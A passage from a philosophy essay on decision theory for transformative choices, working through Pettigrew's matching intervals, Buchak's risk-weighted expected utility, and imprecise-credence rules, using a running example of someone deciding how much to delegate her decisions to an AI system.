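Maximin now picks limited delegation, whose worst score is 50, while every other option has a worst score of 0. The expected-utility case for refusing also weakens, since *q* has to exceed about 0.77 instead of 0.64. But the gap between the best and worst options was only 10 points for the mixed self and 45 for the autonomy self, and the two gaps now count equally. Using this convention means assuming that every candidate self cares equally about the decision, and whether they do is one of the things the chooser would like to find out.

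### Matching intervals

John Harsanyi's method for comparing different people's values relies on empathy. Aneri might ask whether she would rather be her friend Ben in one situation or her friend Camille in another, and then use gambles over such pairs to put both friends' values on one scale. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend the idea that such preferences make sense, but do not think they offer a promising basis for comparing the well-being of different people. Pettigrew has a more practical worry about using them to compare possible selves, which is that in the cases that matter most, a person cannot empathise with who she will become.

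He also considers an approach by Jacob Ross, who looks for outcomes on which different moral theories agree. Aneri's taste in ice cream presumably won't change if she joins the police, so the values of chocolate and vanilla might be used to put her present and future values on one scale. But a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream is still a police officer, and she values being one more than she used to. At most, the difference in value between two lives that are alike except for the ice cream stays constant.

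A difference in value that is the same for every possible self fixes a common unit but not a common zero. A common unit would be enough for the delegation example as long as the credences didn't depend on the choice. If all three candidate selves would mind a toothache equally, for example, the chooser could express every gap in the table in toothaches. But they might not mind it equally, since a change of values might leave her caring more or less intensely about everything.

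Pettigrew's own proposal, matching intervals, fixes the zero too. The person compares how far her utility for one outcome would change between two selves with how far apart two outcomes are for a single self. If *u*₀ is her present function and *u*₁ a future one, she looks for outcomes such that

*u*₀(*o*₁) − *u*₀(*o*₂) = *u*₀(*o*₂) − *u*₁(*o*₂).

Once she has numbers for *u*₀, this equation gives her *u*₁(*o*₂). A second such match, for an outcome that *u*₁ values differently, fixes the rest of *u*₁, because a utility function has only two free parameters.

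Suppose she now holds the autonomy function, which scores refusing at 50, limited delegation at 40 and broad delegation at 5, and wants to place the results function on the same scale. She judges that refusing would lose as much value as the current gap between limited and broad delegation, which is 35 points, so refusing would score 15 for her results self. She judges that broad delegation would gain as much as the current gap between it and refusing, which is 45 points, so it would score 50. Her gambles put limited delegation halfway between those two scores, at 32.5. If the mixed function stays the same, maximin now favours limited delegation instead of refusing. At *q* = 0.2, broad delegation no longer leads in expected utility, because both forms of delegation score 45.

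Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask for these judgements because they compare differences, so nobody has to introspect the absolute strength of a desire. But one of the differences is between an outcome's worth to the chooser now and its worth to her later self. Someone who doubts that the two selves share a scale will doubt that this difference has any size. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul denies that a human can compare what her present life is like with what a vampire's would be like. Paul's claim is about what the chooser can know, so it does not show that there is nothing to compare.

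Paul's doubt is strongest before the choice. Afterwards, a person who remembers her old life may well be able to say how much less she now minds having others decide for her. The chooser could ask such people, but she would then face the problem of comparing different people again. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, report Yoaav Isaacs's objection that fine-graining cannot average the utilities of different parents without further information linking their scales.

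Pettigrew's figures for parenthood show how much depends on how the scales are matched. The expected utility was −0.8, partly because 30 per cent of parents gave parenthood −12. If those parents' points were worth half as much as the prospective parent's, their −12 would be −6 on her scale and the expected utility would be +1.0. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that she could avoid the comparison by estimating her own future utilities without using testimony. She may have to do that anyway for a choice that few people have made, but she then loses the evidence that made fine-graining attractive.

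### The same problem between moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is correct have a similar difficulty. If one theory values only happiness and another only virtue, neither gives an exchange rate between happiness and virtue. Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls this the easy problem because it has several promising solutions, including Ross's shared outcomes and Lockhart's normalisation, although none has become standard. William MacAskill proposes that degrees of moral value are objective quantities like electric charge, so only the unit of measurement is arbitrary. This resembles Pettigrew's realism about strength of desire.

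Ross's method suits moral theories better than selves, because philosophers construct the theories and can see where the theories agree, whereas nobody has a full specification of her future self. But selves have a psychology. If the strength of a desire shows in someone's disappointment or in how hard she works for a thing, researchers can at least investigate it. No comparable evidence exists for how strongly a moral theory values happiness.

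If there is a fact about the common scale that the chooser doesn't know, she might try giving credences to different scales. Suppose, at *q* = 0.2, she thinks it equally likely that the results column is correct as it stands and that its gaps should be half as large. Broad delegation leads limited delegation by 3 points in the first case and trails by 2 in the second, an average lead of half a point. But halving the gaps in the results column is equivalent to leaving that column alone and doubling the gaps in the other two. If she doubles those gaps instead, broad delegation trails by 4 points in the second case and by half a point on average. The verdict depends on which column she holds constant, and the example provides no basis for choosing one. To average over scales, she would first need a fixed unit, such as the toothache, in which to state her uncertainty.

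Carr prefers to do without comparisons between theories. Instead, the chooser assigns credences directly to how good each option is, whichever theory is true. A person choosing for her future self could similarly ask how good broad delegation would be for her, without first listing candidate functions. This works if delegation can be good or bad for her independently of what any particular self would think of it. People who think her good consists in getting what she wants cannot easily accept that.

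The hard problem in Carr's title concerns theories that only rank options. A chooser might similarly know that her results self would prefer broad to limited delegation without knowing by how much. Carr doubts that any credible theory only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it would not imply that the bombing is far worse than giving a dollar less. Selves also seem to have more than a ranking, since anyone who can imagine a future self can usually tell its mild preferences from its strong ones.

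This may be enough to choose between the two forms of delegation. At *q* = 0.2, with the autonomy column fixed, broad delegation has the higher expected utility if her results self would prefer it to limited delegation by more than 17.5 points, half of what her autonomy self would lose by the same move. She can therefore choose without an exact exchange rate between the two selves if she can judge whether her results self's preference for broad delegation would be more or less than half as strong as her autonomy self's preference for limited delegation.

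## Aversion to risk, and choices that change it

Suppose the chooser has found a common scale and trusts her credences. At *q* = 0.2, broad delegation has a higher expected score than limited delegation, 65 to 62, but it carries a one-in-five chance of a score of 5. Many people would give up three points on average to avoid that chance. Expected utility cannot take this preference into account if the scores already measure how much she values each outcome, because the sum then counts the 5 in full.

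### Starting from the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks such a preference can be rational. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives the example of someone choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 to him and has a probability of 0.1, while success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.99. Failure at either is worth 0. Music school has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.99. But he has only one life, and Buchak thinks he may reasonably prefer a nearly certain good career to a small chance of a much better one.

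Buchak's rule is risk-weighted expected utility. The chooser starts with the worst outcome an option could have, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds the improvement from the worst outcome to the next worst, multiplied by a weight that depends on her probability of doing at least that well, and continues in this way up to the best outcome. If an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of getting at least *x*ᵢ, then

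REU(*a*) = *x*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*x*₃ − *x*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁).

The risk function *r* turns each probability into a weight. It never decreases, and it gives an impossible improvement a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements get a weight below their probability, so the chooser is averse to risk. With this function, the would-be musician scores law school at 0.98 and music school at 0.1.

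In the delegation example with *q* = 0.2, limited delegation gives her at least 40 for certain, at least 60 with probability 0.8, and 75 with probability 0.4. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it scores 40 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.16 × 15 = 55.2. Broad delegation scores 5 + 0.64 × 55 + 0.16 × 40 = 46.6, and refusing still scores 50. So moderate aversion to risk moves the choice from broad to limited delegation, and puts broad delegation below refusing. Her probabilities still matter, but the autonomy function gets a weight of 0.36 instead of its probability of 0.2, and the results function gets 0.16 instead of 0.4.

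Buchak thinks many, but not all, risk functions are reasonable. She suggests that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half, though she calls this number very speculative. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) gives this as *r*(0.5) = 1/6, which fits a risk function of about *p*²·⁶. The table shows the best option for each value of *q*, with the remaining credence split equally as before.

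| Risk function | Broad delegation best | Limited delegation best | Refusing best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* (expected utility) | *q* below 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.64 | above 0.64 |
| *p*² | *q* below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.35 | above 0.35 |
| *p*²·⁶ (Buchak's rough limit) | *q* below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.27 | above 0.27 |

A risk function that gave no weight to any probability below 1 would turn the rule into maximin. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it ignores how good the better outcomes might be.

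Aversion to risk in this sense differs from caring less about each additional gain. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed imagines someone who values every dollar equally, has the risk function *p*², and can win or lose $1 on a fair coin toss. The bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 to her, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Adding 67 cents to the losing side would persuade her to bet, but the winning side would need another $2. She also differs from Randell's mountaineers, who value the danger itself as part of the climb.

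Buchak points out that differences in attitude to risk matter most when a choice happens only once and the worst outcomes are much worse than the rest. Over a long series of coin flips, good and bad results nearly cancel, so cautious and bold people would choose alike. Transformative choices rarely come in a series, so they are among the choices where her rule and expected utility are most likely to differ.

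The rule requires the chooser to rank outcomes from worst to best, so levels must be comparable across the three columns, which expected utility with fixed credences does not require. If every autonomy score were 60 points higher, the worst outcome would no longer come from the autonomy function, and broad delegation would beat limited delegation by 67.4 to 66.4 with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

### Paying not to find out

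Buchak's theory is appealing partly because it permits the common pattern of preferences known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so someone who maximises expected utility must rank the options the same way in both pairs.

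Ahmed objects that anyone who departs from expected utility in this way will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. He uses the Allais gambles, but the delegation example can produce the same result. Suppose her credences are 0.1 for the autonomy function, 0.5 for the mixed function and 0.4 for the results function, and her risk function is *p*². She prefers limited delegation, which scores 58.6, to broad delegation, which scores 55.95. A psychologist offers to tell her, reliably and for free, whether she will hold the mixed function. If she learns that she will, the two forms of delegation tie at 60. If she learns that she won't, her credences become 0.2 for the autonomy function and 0.8 for the results function, and she prefers broad delegation by 65.8 to 62.4.

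She prefers limited delegation now, but would not prefer it after hearing either answer. Since she can foresee that an answer could only move her towards broad delegation, she would give up as much as 2.65 points to avoid hearing it. Someone who maximised expected utility would choose broad delegation both before and after a "no", and so would have no reason to avoid the psychologist.

In Ahmed's account, Buchak replies that true information can still lead a person to a worse result. If the chooser will hold the autonomy function, a "no" would double her credence in the results function and lead her to delegate broadly, where she would score 5. Before hearing the answer, she may reasonably think that hearing it isn't worth the risk. Buchak adds that neither the earlier nor the later point of view is better. Ahmed finds this position very strange, because the chooser must think now that the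 information is not worth acting on while knowing that she would disagree once she had it.

Weighting risk can lead a person to have later preferences that she does not share now, even if her values never change. Ahmed compares this to someone who wants exactly one glass of wine but knows that after the first he will want a second. This seems a real problem, and a larger one for a person who is trying to learn what she will become, because anyone facing a transformative choice already has to plan around later preferences that she does not share.

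### When the choice changes her attitude to risk

A transformative experience could also make someone more or less averse to risk. Pettigrew used to think that fine-graining and averaging the utilities of different selves had settled the problem of transformative choices. In *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023), he explains that this possibility changed his mind.

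His example begins with a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who has one of two ailments. Each treatment works perfectly for one ailment and less well for the other.

| Option | Ailment 1 (probability 1/4) | Ailment 2 (probability 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 |

A risk-neutral patient would choose Treatment 2, which has an expected utility of 8 against 7.75. A patient with the risk function *p*² would choose Treatment 1, by 7.19 to 6.5. If the patient's family told the doctor which kind of person she was, he could choose as she would. But suppose she is risk-averse now and will become risk-neutral if and only if she gets Treatment 1 and turns out to have Ailment 2, perhaps because she sees that caution did not save her from the poorer result.

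Pettigrew's method for changing utilities does not work for changing attitudes to risk. If the patient valued Treatment 1 with Ailment 2 at 7 beforehand and at 1 afterwards, the doctor could average the two numbers and put 4 in that cell of the table. But a risk function combines all the cells in a row, so it cannot be set separately for each cell. Averaging the patient's earlier and later functions gives *p*² if she has Ailment 1, and something between *p*² and *p* if she has Ailment 2. The doctor needs one function to evaluate the whole row, and Pettigrew sees no non-arbitrary way to pick it. Averaging these two functions in proportion to the probabilities of the ailments would not help, since weighting by probability alone is what a risk-neutral person does.

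He also tries to include the attitude to risk in the utilities, so that a change of attitude becomes a change of utilities, which he knows how to handle. One can adjust the utilities so that maximising their expected value always gives the same choice as Buchak's rule, but the adjusted utilities can rank a worse result above a better one. Take a safe option worth 4 or 5 with equal probability, and a risky one worth 9 or 1 with equal probability. For someone with the risk function *p*², the safe option's 4 becomes 6 and its 5 becomes 2.5. She would choose the safe option, but if she got the 5, her adjusted utilities would imply that she would rather have got the 4.

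Pettigrew's weighted sum uses the patient's present credences, which she has reason to trust until she learns more, because credences respond to evidence. One might argue that her present attitude to risk should likewise settle the matter. But Buchak sees little hope that people will converge on a single attitude to risk, which makes a change in it look more like a change of taste. If so, a patient who gives weight to her later tastes would need some reason to ignore her later attitude to risk.

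### Counting complaints

Pettigrew looks for help in a proposal about choosing for other people, where respecting their attitudes to risk can lead to odd results. In an example of Mogensen's, two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The flip is certain to raise their total from 10 to 11, but if both have the risk function *p*², each values it at only 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. The decision-maker must either do what both of them oppose or pick the option with the lower total however the coin lands. Cibinel (2022) credits this kind of dilemma to Simon Blessenohl and, in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, offers a way out by asking what complaints each option would give people.

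In Pettigrew's account of the model, a person has a legitimate complaint only if she would have chosen a different option and that option would have turned out better for her. The strength of the complaint is the utility she missed. In the hospital example, a patient given Treatment 2 for Ailment 1 has a complaint of 8. She is risk-averse and would have chosen Treatment 1, which would have given her 10 instead of 2. A patient given Treatment 1 for Ailment 2 has become risk-neutral and would have chosen Treatment 2, so she has a complaint of 3. The other two combinations produce no complaint.

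Treatment 1's worst complaint is 3 and the other treatment's is 8, so choosing the treatment with the smaller worst complaint favours Treatment 1. Pettigrew objects that this rule is about as risk-averse as a rule can be, because it considers only the worst case. The doctor is supposed to judge fairly between a cautious self and a risk-neutral one, but using this rule favours the cautious self from the start. The rule also ignores that the complaint of 8 is a third as likely to arise as the complaint of 3.

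Taking the probabilities into account brings back the original dispute. A risk-neutral self would choose Treatment 2 because its average complaint is lower, at 2 compared with 2.25 for Treatment 1. A risk-averse self would weight the complaints with her own function, get 2.81 for Treatment 1 and 3.5 for Treatment 2, and choose Treatment 1. Pettigrew ends without a solution.

The selves do not always disagree in this way. Suppose the person choosing how much to delegate is risk-averse, with risk function *p*², and would become risk-neutral only if she came to hold the results function. At *q* = 0.2, the worst complaint is 50 for refusing, 25 for limited delegation and 35 for broad delegation, so the cautious rule favours limited delegation. The average complaint is 10 for limited delegation and 7 for broad delegation. Weighting the complaints with *p*² gives 16 and 12.6. Both risk attitudes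 therefore favour broad delegation when applied to complaints, but the risk-averse self would have rejected it if she had looked at the outcomes themselves. A chooser who adopted the complaints model would need a reason to care more about complaints than about how well she ends up.

### Choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who chooses for someone else should adopt that person's attitude to risk. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, contrasts Buchak, who thinks people take themselves to be required to do so, with Luc Bovens, who thinks it reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves. Thoma also cites a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for them. In medicine, Nicholas Makins argues that the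 patient's attitude should count and the doctor's should not, as Weiss Goitiandia reports in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*

Buchak argues that someone choosing for another person should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason, unless she knows that the person has a different one. The aim of this Risk Principle is to take only those risks that no reasonable person could reject as too great. For example, a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs his passengers' permission to drive them in that car, but he doesn't need it to arrive late because he was fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to go without. Buchak admits that she does not know why taking too much risk for others differs in this way from taking too little, but thinks that the principle fits how people judge such cases.

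Buchak applies it to climate policy, where future people cannot tell anyone how much risk they would accept. In her illustration, unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −10,000 to future people and otherwise give them 500. Restrictions cut the chance to 1 per cent but otherwise give them 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. Someone with the risk function *p*²·⁵ would strongly prefer the restrictions, and she thinks policymakers should assume that future people are about that cautious.

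A person's future self is also absent when she chooses, and Pettigrew thinks a conscious patient choosing her own treatment is in the same position as the doctor. But Buchak's argument only partly carries over, because people may take risks for themselves that they may not impose on others. The driver could reasonably go without a seatbelt if he were alone. How far this freedom extends to a transformative choice depends on whether the later self is close enough to the present one to count as the person taking the risk. The chooser also has better evidence about her later self than a policymaker has about people in the next century, because her present attitude to risk is some guide to her later one. This evidence is weakest when the choice is likely to change that attitude.

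The claim that nobody can fault a cautious choice faces a further difficulty. If the chooser refuses both kinds of delegation and comes to hold the results function, she scores 50, whereas broad delegation would have given her 100. Under Cibinel's model, a risk-neutral self would have a complaint of 50, the largest in the example. Buchak's principle gives her no such complaint. Someone who thinks the later self could fairly resent her earlier self for giving up an opportunity will doubt the principle here, at least for choices within one life.

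The principle also concerns only attitudes to risk. Buchak thinks there is no default for ordinary tastes, so someone buying ice cream for a friend may pick chocolate or vanilla on the slightest evidence. She makes an exception if people who dislike chocolate dislike it much more than others dislike vanilla, because chocolate is then the risky choice. Broad delegation is like chocolate in this exception, since the autonomy function scores it 45 points below refusing. But caution does not always mean refusing. At *q* = 0.2, even the most cautious function in the table above gives the highest score to limited delegation, at 52.6, compared with 50 for refusing and 39.5 for broad delegation.

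## Imprecise credences and undecided values

Buchak's rule lets a person give a probability more or less weight, but she must have a probability to weight. Someone among the first to delegate broadly to an AI system may not have one. Her evidence might show only that *q*, her credence that she will come to hold the autonomy function, should lie between 0.2 and 0.8. One response is to represent her beliefs with a credal set instead of a single value for *q*. In the example, the set contains every probability assignment with *q* in that range. To keep the arithmetic simple, each assignment still splits the remaining probability equally between the mixed function and the results function.

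### Not knowing one's mind and not having made it up

*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) distinguishes two things that a range like this can mean. A person may have a single credence that she can't state exactly, which Levi calls imprecise. Or she may regard every number in the range as permissible because she thinks her evidence gives her no reason to use one instead of another. Levi calls this kind of credence indeterminate, although many later writers call it "imprecise" too. The difference affects how she should choose, because a single credence should guide all her choices even if she can't state it exactly, whereas an indeterminate credence gives her no single number to use.

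Levi treats values in the same way. A person may have a set of utility functions that she regards as permissible standards, without having settled on any of them. So far, the columns of the delegation table have stood for people she might become, and she has been unsure which. On Levi's approach, they can also stand for standards by which she could judge her life now, and she has not decided between them. This reading suits someone who finds it odd to assign probabilities to her later values because she thinks they are partly up to her.

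A lack of experience can also leave values unsettled. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, describes a college graduate who cannot put a precise value on life as a physician. More reflection may not help her, because it cannot replace experience. Weirich's rule assumes that choosing an option does not alter the chooser's utilities, so it covers her inexperience but not choices that change what she wants.

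When both beliefs and values are unsettled, Levi combines every permissible probability assignment with every permissible utility function. He acknowledges that this has an awkward result. Suppose someone wavers between two outlooks. In one, she expects rain and loves walking in it, and in the other, she expects a dry day and loves dry walks. Both outlooks favour a walk, but Levi's procedure also pairs the expectation of rain with the love of dry walks, which favours staying at home. Levi thinks he can answer this objection, but it matters for choices that change people, because a person's beliefs about a new life and her values may well change together.

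### Four rules for choosing with a set

With *q* between 0.2 and 0.8, each option has a range of expected utilities. The table also shows what happens if better evidence lowers the upper limit of *q* to 0.6.

| Option | Expected utility, *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 | Expected utility, *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 throughout | 50 throughout |
| Limited delegation | 62 falling to 45.5 | 62 falling to 51 |
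| Broad delegation | 65 falling to 20 | 65 falling to 35 |

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability assignment in the chooser's set. The wider range includes both thresholds from the expected-utility calculation, about 0.26 and 0.64, so each option is best somewhere in it and she may choose any of them. The narrower range does not reach 0.64, so refusing is never best and she may not choose it.

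If several options pass, Levi allows a second test, which he calls security. In one version, she picks the E-admissible option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. With the wider range she refuses, because the lowest expected utility of refusing is 50, compared with 45.5 for limited delegation and 20 for broad delegation. With the narrower range she chooses limited delegation, whose lowest expected utility is 51. Levi does not require anyone to use this test. He regards a concern for security as a further part of a person's goals, which she may consult once expected utility has not settled the choice. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences*, finds this kind of rule very plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than merely giving up a complete ranking of the options does.

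Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley endorsed, excludes an option only if some other single option has a higher expected utility on every assignment in the set. In the delegation example, it gives the same verdicts as E-admissibility. With the wider range, no option beats another on every assignment, and with the narrower range, limited delegation beats refusing on all of them. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, as *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) points out, but they can disagree when there are more.

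Maxmin expected utility, also called gamma-maximin, applies the security test alone to every option. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed it as a requirement. The rule also selects refusing with the wider range and limited delegation with the narrower one. In this example, no option's expected utility increases as *q* rises, so each option's expected utility is lowest at the top of the range. The rule therefore selects the same option as expected utility with *q* = 0.8, and would do so even if *q* could be as low as zero.

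Under the economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule, the chooser leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected utility on every assignment in the set. With the wider range, someone who makes her own decisions should continue to do so, because limited delegation does worse than refusing to delegate at *q* = 0.8. Someone who has already delegated broadly should also continue, because broad delegation does better than either alternative at *q* = 0.2. With the narrower range, someone who makes her own decisions should move to limited delegation, while someone who has delegated broadly should still not change.

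| Rule | *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 | *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Any option | Limited or broad |
| E-admissibility, then security | Refuse | Limited |
| Maximality | Any option | Limited or broad |
| Maxmin expected utility | Refuse | Limited |
| Inertia | Keep the present arrangement | Move from refusing to limited; otherwise stay |

Inertia is therefore cautious only if the present arrangement is safe. It can also preserve a choice made on unreliable evidence. Suppose encouraging reports persuade the chooser that *q* is between 0.1 and 0.25. Broad delegation then has the highest expected utility throughout the range, so she adopts it. If the reports later prove unreliable and her range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8, the rule keeps her in broad delegation, although it would not have led her to adopt it if she had started with that range. This seems a serious defect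 when the arrangement is hard to undo.

Maxmin expected utility has a different weakness, because it compares expected utilities calculated at different values of *q*. If every autonomy score were 30 points higher, the lowest expected utilities would be 56 for refusing, 68 for limited delegation and 44 for broad delegation, and maxmin would switch from refusing to limited delegation. This is again the problem of comparing levels between selves, which also affects the security test. The extra points don't affect E-admissibility, maximality or inertia, which compare options at one value of *q* at a time.

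E-admissibility does not need a common scale if the chooser treats the columns as undecided standards and has no view about their relative importance. She only has to find the best option in each column. Refusing is best on the autonomy function, broad delegation is best on the results function, and limited and broad delegation tie for best on the mixed function. She may therefore choose any of the three. She avoids comparing her possible selves, but the rule gives her no guidance.

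### An option that is never best

E-admissibility and maxmin can disagree more sharply than the example shows. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a case in which maxmin picks the only option that E-admissibility excludes. The chooser's credence in an event runs from 0.25 to 0.75. One option pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, a second pays 1 if the event does not happen and nothing otherwise, and a third pays 0.4 for certain.

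Whatever the probability of the event, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the certain 0.4 never has the highest expected value and is not E-admissible. But each bet's lowest expected value is 0.25, so maxmin selects the certain 0.4. Maximality permits all three options, because neither bet has a higher expected value than the certain payment for every probability.

The same thing happens in the delegation example if the chooser has a fourth option. Suppose she could also withdraw, giving up the automated services she already uses, and withdrawing would score 70 under the autonomy function, 30 under the mixed function and 20 under the results function. Its expected utility is 25 + 45*q*, which makes it the best option when *q* is above about 0.59. Below that, either limited or broad delegation is best. Refusing is no longer best at any value of *q*, so E-admissibility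 rules it out. Maxmin still recommends refusing, because its lowest expected utility, 50, is the highest of the four.

The security test now picks limited delegation, whose lowest value is the highest among the remaining options. So adding the option to withdraw has moved her from refusing to limited delegation, even though she does not withdraw. Levi accepts that his approach breaks the usual rules of consistent choice, since refusing is admissible against each of the other options on its own but not against all of them together. He thinks this should be expected when a person's probabilities don't rank her options. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, likewise argues that a rational person with vague probabilities looks for a robust choice, and that whether a choice is robust depends on what else is available.

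Levi objects that maximality ignores differences that should matter. If one bet pays 55 when an event happens and loses 45 when it doesn't, and another does the reverse, then at least one has a positive expected value whatever the event's probability, so a person who may take either should not decline both. If the bets pay 45 and lose 55 instead, both have a negative expected value when the event is 50 per cent likely, so declining both is reasonable. When the probability may be anything from 0 to 1, maximality permits declining both bets in either case. For Levi, choosing an option that is best on none of the probabilities the chooser allows is a mistake like judging a proposition true after ruling out every possibility in which it is true.

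Walley replies that the two rules coincide if the chooser may also pick at random. In the four-option example, she could use a random device that gave limited delegation a 62 per cent chance and withdrawing a 38 per cent chance. Its expected utility would be about 51.4 for every value of *q*, which is always better than refusing, so maximality would then exclude refusing too. Levi thinks people rarely have all such random mixtures available as options. He may be right in general, but a person deciding how to live could use a random device. Many people would feel that she shouldn't, perhaps because she would be leaving to chance something she wants to decide for herself. The numbers in the table don't include that concern.

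### Neophobia on Levi's theory

Levi's theory allows for the rational neophobia Collins had in mind. The chooser can decline to assign probabilities to the values she might hold and treat the three functions as standards she has not decided between. Refusing is then E-admissible because it is best on the autonomy function. The security test would also favour it, since its lowest score is 50, compared with 40 and 5 for the other options.

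The theory permits her to refuse but doesn't require it, because broad delegation is also E-admissible and nobody has to apply the security test. A bold person and a timid one could therefore face the same decision table with the same unsettled values, choose differently, and both be rational. This account seems closer to what Collins wanted than subtracting points for novelty, since the timid person doesn't need to put a number on her unease.

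Levi's theory also explains why some neophobia looks unreasonable. A newcomer who has heard from the Mystery Closet's delighted visitors could hardly regard a utility function as permissible if it ranked staying outside above entering, so staying outside would not be E-admissible.

Refusal is justified, though, because at least one standard she takes seriously ranks it best. The strangeness of the new life explains why she has not settled on a standard, but it is not itself a reason against that life. A neophobe who thinks it is would still have to include her dislike of strangeness in her values. Refusal also becomes inadmissible if she has the option to withdraw and considers only weightings with *q* between 0.2 and 0.8.

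### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no acceptable decision rule exists for people with imprecise credences. His argument uses two bets that a person knows she will be offered in quick succession. Suppose the bets are about whether she will come to hold the autonomy function. Bet A loses 10 if she will and wins 15 if she won't. Bet B wins 15 if she will and loses 10 if she won't. If she takes both, she is certain to gain 5.

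Suppose a person is offered two bets on a claim to which she gives credence *q*. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, so taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. If she has a precise credence and maximises expected utility, she will never turn down both, because bet A is worth taking if *q* is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4. But if *q* runs from 0.2 to 0.8, bet A has an expected value of −$5 at the top of the range and bet B has the same value at the bottom. Applied to each bet separately, E-admissibility permits her to turn down both, and maxmin expected utility requires it. Elga finds it irrational to give up a certain gain in this way and concludes that credences should be precise.

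One reply is that she should consider the two offers together. In 1999, Levi had answered a similar worry of Walley's by saying that someone who expects to face both choices should treat them as a single choice. Turning down both bets is then not E-admissible, because taking both is better by 5 whatever the probability. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that she already has to consider what she will do about bet B to calculate the value of bet A properly.

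A maxmin chooser with this kind of foresight takes both bets. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, reasons backwards from the second bet. If she has taken bet A, adding bet B gives her a certain 5, while keeping A alone could have an expected value of −5, so she will add B. If she has turned A down, she will turn B down as well. When she considers A, she is therefore choosing between 5 and 0, so she takes it. Bradley reports that Elga has conceded this point.

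The inertia rule does worse. Suppose she has taken bet A, which is now her status quo. At *q* = 0.2, bet A has an expected value of 10, more than the certain 5 she would have after adding bet B, so the rule forbids adding B. Foreseeing this, she will not take bet A, and she ends up with nothing. The rule would permit both bets if she could commit to them as a package.

Chandler also questions whether turning down both bets is always irrational. Elga defends that claim only by inviting readers to imagine a person who does it. Chandler shows that at least one of the rules for credal sets satisfies a slightly weaker requirement than Elga's, but the most permissive rules violate even that one.

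Sarah Moss replies that when someone with an imprecise credence acts, she identifies with one precise credence in her range, and that for psychological reasons she can rarely change it at a moment's notice. A person who turns down bet A because she identifies with a high *q* will usually still identify with it when bet B arrives, and will take B. But Moss thinks she may reasonably change over a longer period. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) retells Moss's example of a woman whose elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. One day the woman thinks her mother will be happier with her, and declines to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next morning, with no new evidence, she thinks the opposite, and declines to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have gained her a ticket, but it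 seems harsh to call her irrational.

Lennertz explains identification as acceptance, which means taking something for granted when planning without necessarily believing it. When drawing up a budget, a builder might accept that every subcontractor will charge the top of the quoted range. Similarly, the chooser might accept that *q* is 0.5 while arranging next year's finances, and accept a different figure when she next reviews them.

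These replies are weaker when years separate the two decisions. Foresight helps only if she can predict how she will choose later, which may be impossible if she expects her values to change. Moss's view would allow the change of mind even if it made her worse off, and she can lose more than a bus ticket. Suppose that *q* runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chooser loses 1 point each time she changes arrangement. E-admissibility allows her to move from refusing to limited delegation, because at *q* = 0.3 the expected gain exceeds that loss. It also allows her to move back later, because the same is true of the return move at *q* = 0.8. She would then be refusing again, with 48 points instead of 50, and could repeat the loop. The main attraction of inertia is that it prevents this.

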